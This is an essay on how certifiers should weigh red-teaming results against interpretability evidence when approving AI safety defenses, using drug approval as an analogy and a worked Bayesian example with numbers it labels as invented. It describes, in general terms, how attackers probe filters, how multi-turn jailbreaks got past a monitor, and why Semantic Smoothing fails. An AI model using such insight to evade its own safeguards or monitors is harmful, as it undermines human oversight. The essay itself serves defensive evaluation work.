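Approving a drug before anyone fully understands it can harm patients. The FDA approved the HIV drug abacavir in 1998, but researchers did not report the gene variant behind its life-threatening reaction until 2002. Waiting for that discovery would have spared the patients who reacted, but it would also have kept the drug from everyone else. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, is a stronger case against approval without understanding. Parkkinen and colleagues cite Donald Gillies's argument that regulators would have had to consider evidence of mechanisms to avoid that disaster.

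An unexplained weakness in a defense is worse in one respect than an unexplained side effect of a drug, because attackers can exploit it. The share of patients who reacted to abacavir didn't rise while the cause was unknown. But if 5% of attacks get past a filter and nobody knows why, attackers can find out which ones work and send only those, which raises their success rate.

### London's argument that tests are enough

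In a 2019 article on AI in medical decisions, London argued from drug approval that people should judge an AI system by how well it does in rigorous tests and need not insist on an explanation. Ratti and Zuchowski set out the reasoning. Much of what doctors know about drugs is "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". It consists of associations between treatments and results, with little theory behind them, and often nobody can say why a drug works. Machine learning has the same three features. Medicine produces reliable results despite them by using methods such as, above all, randomized trials.

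One of the cases Ratti and Zuchowski discuss shows how careful documentation might replace an explanation. A program that ranked pneumonia patients by their risk of dying put people with asthma in the low-risk group. The data reflected the aggressive treatment such patients usually receive, so the program was a bad guide to who needed treatment. Some researchers took this as a reason to prefer simpler models that people can understand. Ratti and Zuchowski reply that anyone who had written down what the data measured and what the program was for could have seen the mismatch without understanding the program's calculations.

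This is a good reply when somebody thinks to ask the right question, but programs can also rely on things nobody suspected. Ratti and Zuchowski mention programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that learned to use irrelevant differences between data sets, probably including how the patients were positioned. They accept that explainability tools can expose such shortcuts, for example by showing that a program used parts of an image unrelated to the disease. But they don't think these tools provide positive evidence that a system works.

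If they are right, interpretability could give a certifier reasons to reject a defense but never to accept one. This seems too strict. If a method usually finds shortcuts where they exist, finding none in a defense is some evidence that the defense has none. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the method misses shortcuts, just as the evidence from a red team's failure to break in depends on how often the red team misses vulnerabilities.

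### Where the comparison with medicine fails

London's argument depends on trials being a good guide to later patients. Changes in a disease can make them a worse guide. For example, Ratti and Zuchowski describe a program that recognizes COVID-19 partly by symptoms such as loss of smell, and would become less accurate as the virus mutated and the symptoms changed. But the virus would not be mutating in response to the program, whereas attackers can read a published test report, see which attacks failed and try something else. London's argument therefore applies well to how often a defense refuses harmless requests, but much less well to how often attacks succeed.

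AI testers also have an advantage that medical researchers lack. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so researchers need two groups and random assignment to make them comparable. Engineers can repeatedly send the same attack to the same model with the defense on and then off, so they can be confident that the defense made the difference for *that* attack. Randomized trials are medicine's best solution to confounding, which AI testers can largely avoid. Such trials don't solve the testers' main problem, which is that future attacks may be unlike past ones.

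Models are also much easier to inspect than patients, because researchers can record every activation and change any of them without hurting anybody. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that a drug's mechanism may be about as complex as a machine learning model, so neither may ever be fully understandable. But experiments on models are far cheaper, which weakens the argument that certifiers should do without evidence of mechanism because doctors often have to.

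Publishing an explanation of how a filter works can do harm, however, because it tells attackers what to avoid. The European Commission's chapter lets companies omit details from their public summaries if publishing them would weaken a safety measure. A certifier should still see the full explanation and give it to the red team, because attackers may work it out anyway.

### Requiring both kinds, or weighing each by its quality

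Parkkinen and colleagues think medicine usually needs both trials and evidence of mechanisms, and they compare the combination to reinforced concrete, where steel makes up for concrete's weaknesses. Like Williamson, they accept that trials alone are occasionally enough. They also list situations where evidence of mechanisms obtained outside trials is particularly important, several of which have close counterparts in AI security.

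| Situation in medicine | Counterpart for a defense |
|---|---|
| Trials give conflicting results. | A bounty program finds no universal jailbreak, but outside experts find one. |
| Trials are too small to measure the outcome of interest, such as a rare side effect. | Red-teamers make 198,000 attempts and find one serious vulnerability. |
| Few trials cover the people who will take the drug. | Attackers will use methods that nobody has tried. |
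| The treatment is a device, and how it interacts with the body isn't obvious. | The defense combines a filter, a model and ordinary software. |

By this list, certifiers need evidence of mechanism as much as doctors do, but they may not be able to get it. Interpretability can't yet reliably predict how a defense will do against new kinds of attack, so strictly requiring both kinds of evidence for every defense would block many useful ones and encourage developers to submit untested explanations.

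A more flexible approach is to accept either red-teaming results or mechanistic evidence and weigh them by their quality. This is close to Howick's view that good evidence protects us from error better than varied evidence does. A defense with an outstanding red-teaming record could then be certified without an explanation of why it works. An assistant could be certified as unable to send unauthorized email mainly because someone had read its code and found no means of sending email.

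To weigh evidence this way, a certifier needs a single measure of quality for both red-team reports and interpretability studies. One suitable measure is how much more likely the evidence would be if the defense were robust than if it were flawed.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A defense is *robust* if no attacker of a stated kind can break it within a stated budget, and *flawed* otherwise. Suppose 10% of the defenses developers submit for certification are robust. The true share is unknown, but a low figure is reasonable given how many published defenses have failed against adaptive attackers.

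An ordinary red team misses the flaw in 30% of flawed defenses. It passes 95% of robust ones and wrongly fails the rest, for example by grading a harmless answer as harmful. Out of 1,000 defenses, 100 are robust, and 95 of those pass. The other 900 are flawed, and 270 of those pass. So of the 365 defenses that pass, 95 (26%) are robust.

Now suppose researchers also study each model's internals and report a favorable finding if the defense seems to work for the reason its developers gave. With a weak method, 70% of robust defenses and 40% of flawed ones get a favorable finding. About 66.5 of the 95 robust defenses that passed and 108 of the 270 flawed ones that passed would then get one too, so a defense with both results has a 38% chance of being robust (66.5/174.5). If a well-validated method gives the same share of robust defenses a favorable finding but only 10% of flawed ones, 27 flawed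 defenses remain and the chance rises to 71%.

By Bayes' theorem, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the defense is robust by P(evidence | robust) / P(evidence | flawed). This ratio is 3.2 for the ordinary red team, 1.75 for the weak finding and 7 for the well-validated one. It is 19 for a strong red team that misses 5% of flaws.

| Evidence, all favorable | Chance that the defense is robust |
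|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Ordinary red team | 26% |
| Ordinary red team and weak finding | 38% |
| Ordinary red team and well-validated finding | 71% |
| Strong red team | 68% |
| Strong red team and weak finding | 79% |
| Strong red team and well-validated finding | 94% |

Improving the red team helps nearly as much as adding a well-validated interpretability finding to an ordinary red team's results. A certifier with a limited budget should therefore pursue whichever is easier to get. At present that is probably the better red team, since automated attackers are already finding flaws that people missed, and no interpretability method has a known error rate as low as the one in the example.

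A detailed explanation of how a defense works can be very weak evidence that it is robust. Suppose researchers can trace a filter's decision through forty components of a network, but they could do the same for 65% of flawed filters and 70% of robust ones. A successful trace is then less than 1.1 times as likely for a robust filter as for a flawed one, so it barely helps distinguish them, however accurate it is.

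Certifiers could estimate these rates by giving both teams a set of defenses, some with weaknesses that an independent group had planted, and counting each team's mistakes. The main drawback is that planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make both teams look better than they are.

### When the two kinds of evidence make the same mistakes

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two kinds of evidence are independent once we know whether the defense is robust or flawed. This means flawed defenses that pass red-teaming must be no more likely than other flawed defenses to pass interpretability analysis.

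Red-teaming and interpretability can easily miss the same flaw. If a defense fails only in long conversations, a red team that sends single messages will miss the flaw, and researchers who train their probes on single messages may miss it for the same reason.

In the example, the well-validated method gives a favorable result for 90 of the 900 flawed defenses. If these 90 are spread evenly, 27 of them are among the 270 flawed defenses that passed the red team, and a defense with both favorable results has a 71% chance of being robust. In the worst case, all 90 passed the red team, and the chance falls to 66.5/156.5, or 42%. In the best case, the red team catches all 90, and every defense with both favorable results is robust.

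The value of a study therefore depends heavily on whether it can detect flaws the red team missed, as well as on its overall accuracy. An interpretability team should concentrate on what the red team had no time or means to try. A second red team should do the same, because it adds little if it uses the first team's methods.

### When a finding about the mechanism should block approval

The example also shows how much more we learn from finding a weakness than from finding none. Suppose researchers report a weakness in 30% of flawed defenses and 2% of robust ones. A defense that has passed the strong red team has a 68% chance of being robust. That chance drops to 12% if the researchers report a weakness, but rises only to 75% if they report none.

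If evidence about how a defense works shows that it relies on an assumption that fails for inputs an attacker could actually send, certifiers can therefore reasonably withhold a certificate that the test results would otherwise justify. If researchers can break the defense only by setting activations directly, the weakness may not matter for a model that people can reach only through a website, but it matters a great deal for one that anyone can download.

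The veto should normally be temporary. The developer can repair the weakness, or a red team can make a substantial effort to exploit it. If the red team fails, the certifier has evidence that the original tests didn't provide. An explanation should never overrule a successful attack, because a defense that someone has broken within the stated budget isn't robust.

Sometimes a certifier can find a flaw in a defense before anyone tests it. Pratap and colleagues recommend starting an audit by writing down the assumption the defense depends on. Semantic Smoothing, one defense they studied, rewrites a prompt in several ways that preserve its meaning and goes by the majority of the results. This assumes that rewriting will break an attack. But if a jailbreak works because of what it means, a rewrite that preserves the meaning should preserve the jailbreak too. Pratap and colleagues predicted that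 the defense would not help, and the average attack success rate was 16.0% with it and 13.3% without it.

Their next step is to do the arithmetic. Some defenses offer a mathematical guarantee based on a majority vote among N randomly altered copies of a prompt. The guarantee requires statistical confidence that more than half of all possible copies would get the same verdict. Even if all N copies agree, the lower end of the 95% interval for that share is only

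0.025^(1/N),

which is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six. A developer who uses five copies therefore can't claim the guarantee, however well the defense does in tests.

Knowledge of mechanisms can also show that a test was faulty. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a study in which a program seemed to detect cancers from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. But some of the microbes it relied on had never been reported in people, and some were known from extreme environments where no humans live. Another team later showed that errors in the data had invalidated the results. A certifier who notices a similar anomaly should set aside even a nearly perfect score until someone has explained the anomaly.

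### When it can extend a test result

Companies often want a certificate to cover more than the red team tested. Pratap and colleagues' results show why this is dangerous. OLMo-3.1 and DeepSeek-r1 both refused every single-message jailbreak. But attacks spread over several messages succeeded 5.0% of the time against OLMo-3.1 and 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek-r1, even with a monitor running.

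Evidence of mechanism can justify extending test results to a new setting if all the relevant mechanisms are similar there, as in extrapolation from animals to people. Parkkinen and colleagues add that the mechanism must account for the size of the effect in the original setting.

Suppose a company's filter blocked 95 of 100 attacks in English, and the company wants to use it in Portuguese. Its engineers believe the filter works because the model represents requests for weapons instructions in a particular way. They should disable that representation and count how many of the 95 blocked attacks now get through. If only 30 do, the engineers haven't explained most of the filter's success and have little reason to expect the same rate in Portuguese. If 90 do, they should check that the same requests in Portuguese produce the same representation, and look for anything new in the Portuguese setup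 that might interfere, such as a translation step before the filter.

If the explanation passes these checks, the company may need only a shorter red-teaming campaign in Portuguese, aimed at the points where the two languages are most likely to differ. The FDA used similar reasoning when it extended ivacaftor's approval to further mutations. The company would still need some tests, because attackers who write in Portuguese may use tricks that nobody has tried in English.

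The case for extension is strongest when the mechanism is in ordinary code that someone has checked, as with CaMeL, but the case covers only the actions the code controls.

### When it should count for little

Explanations that developers devise after seeing the test results deserve little weight until someone tests them on new data. Findings from a different model or an earlier version of the same model also deserve little weight, as does a mere correlation between attacks and a probe's score. A certifier should also discount an explanation that no attacker has had a chance to exploit.

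Interpretability also adds little to certification when tests are enough, as they are for measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. It might help engineers reduce these mistaken refusals, but the certifier doesn't need it to estimate their rate.

### How the stakes change the answer

How confident a certifier needs to be depends on what happens if the defense fails. Let B be the benefit of relying on a robust defense, L the average loss from relying on a flawed one, and p the chance that the defense is robust. If not relying on it has no benefit or loss, then relying on it is worthwhile when

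pB > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(L + B).

For a math tutor that might give away answers, the loss could be a quarter of the benefit. The threshold is then 20%, so passing the ordinary red team, which gives 26% in the example above, would be enough. Requiring an interpretability study would only add expense and might lead a small company to offer the tutor with no defense at all. For an assistant with access to customers' files, the loss might be twice the benefit, so the threshold would be 67%. Passing the strong red team alone would just reach it, and so would passing the ordinary red team with a well-validated interpretability finding.

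For a filter that keeps people from getting help with biological weapons, the loss could easily be 99 times the benefit, which puts the threshold at 99%. Nothing in the table reaches that. Starting from 10%, the ratios for all the evidence would have to multiply to 891. A red team could reach that figure alone only if it missed no more than about one flaw in 900. With a well-validated and independent interpretability finding, it could miss about one in 130. Interpretability is therefore most valuable when the stakes are high, but even with a good finding, the red team probably couldn't meet the required standard, or couldn't show that it had.

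A developer in this position can also reduce the loss from a failure. The EU code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users at first and widening it gradually as monitoring shows how people use the model. The AI Security Institute also includes measures that keep attackers from reaching the system and measures that keep the safeguards effective over time. If these measures cut the loss from 99 times the benefit to nine times, the threshold falls to 90%, and the best combination in the table would meet it. If the loss is still too large, the developer can withhold the model.

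High stakes are also a reason to make certificates expire sooner. The EU code requires companies to update their safety reports when a model's abilities or uses change materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. New attack tools can make an old red-teaming result obsolete even if the model stays the same. A certifier should therefore repeat the red-teaming whenever attackers get substantially better tools, and recheck the explanation after every retraining.
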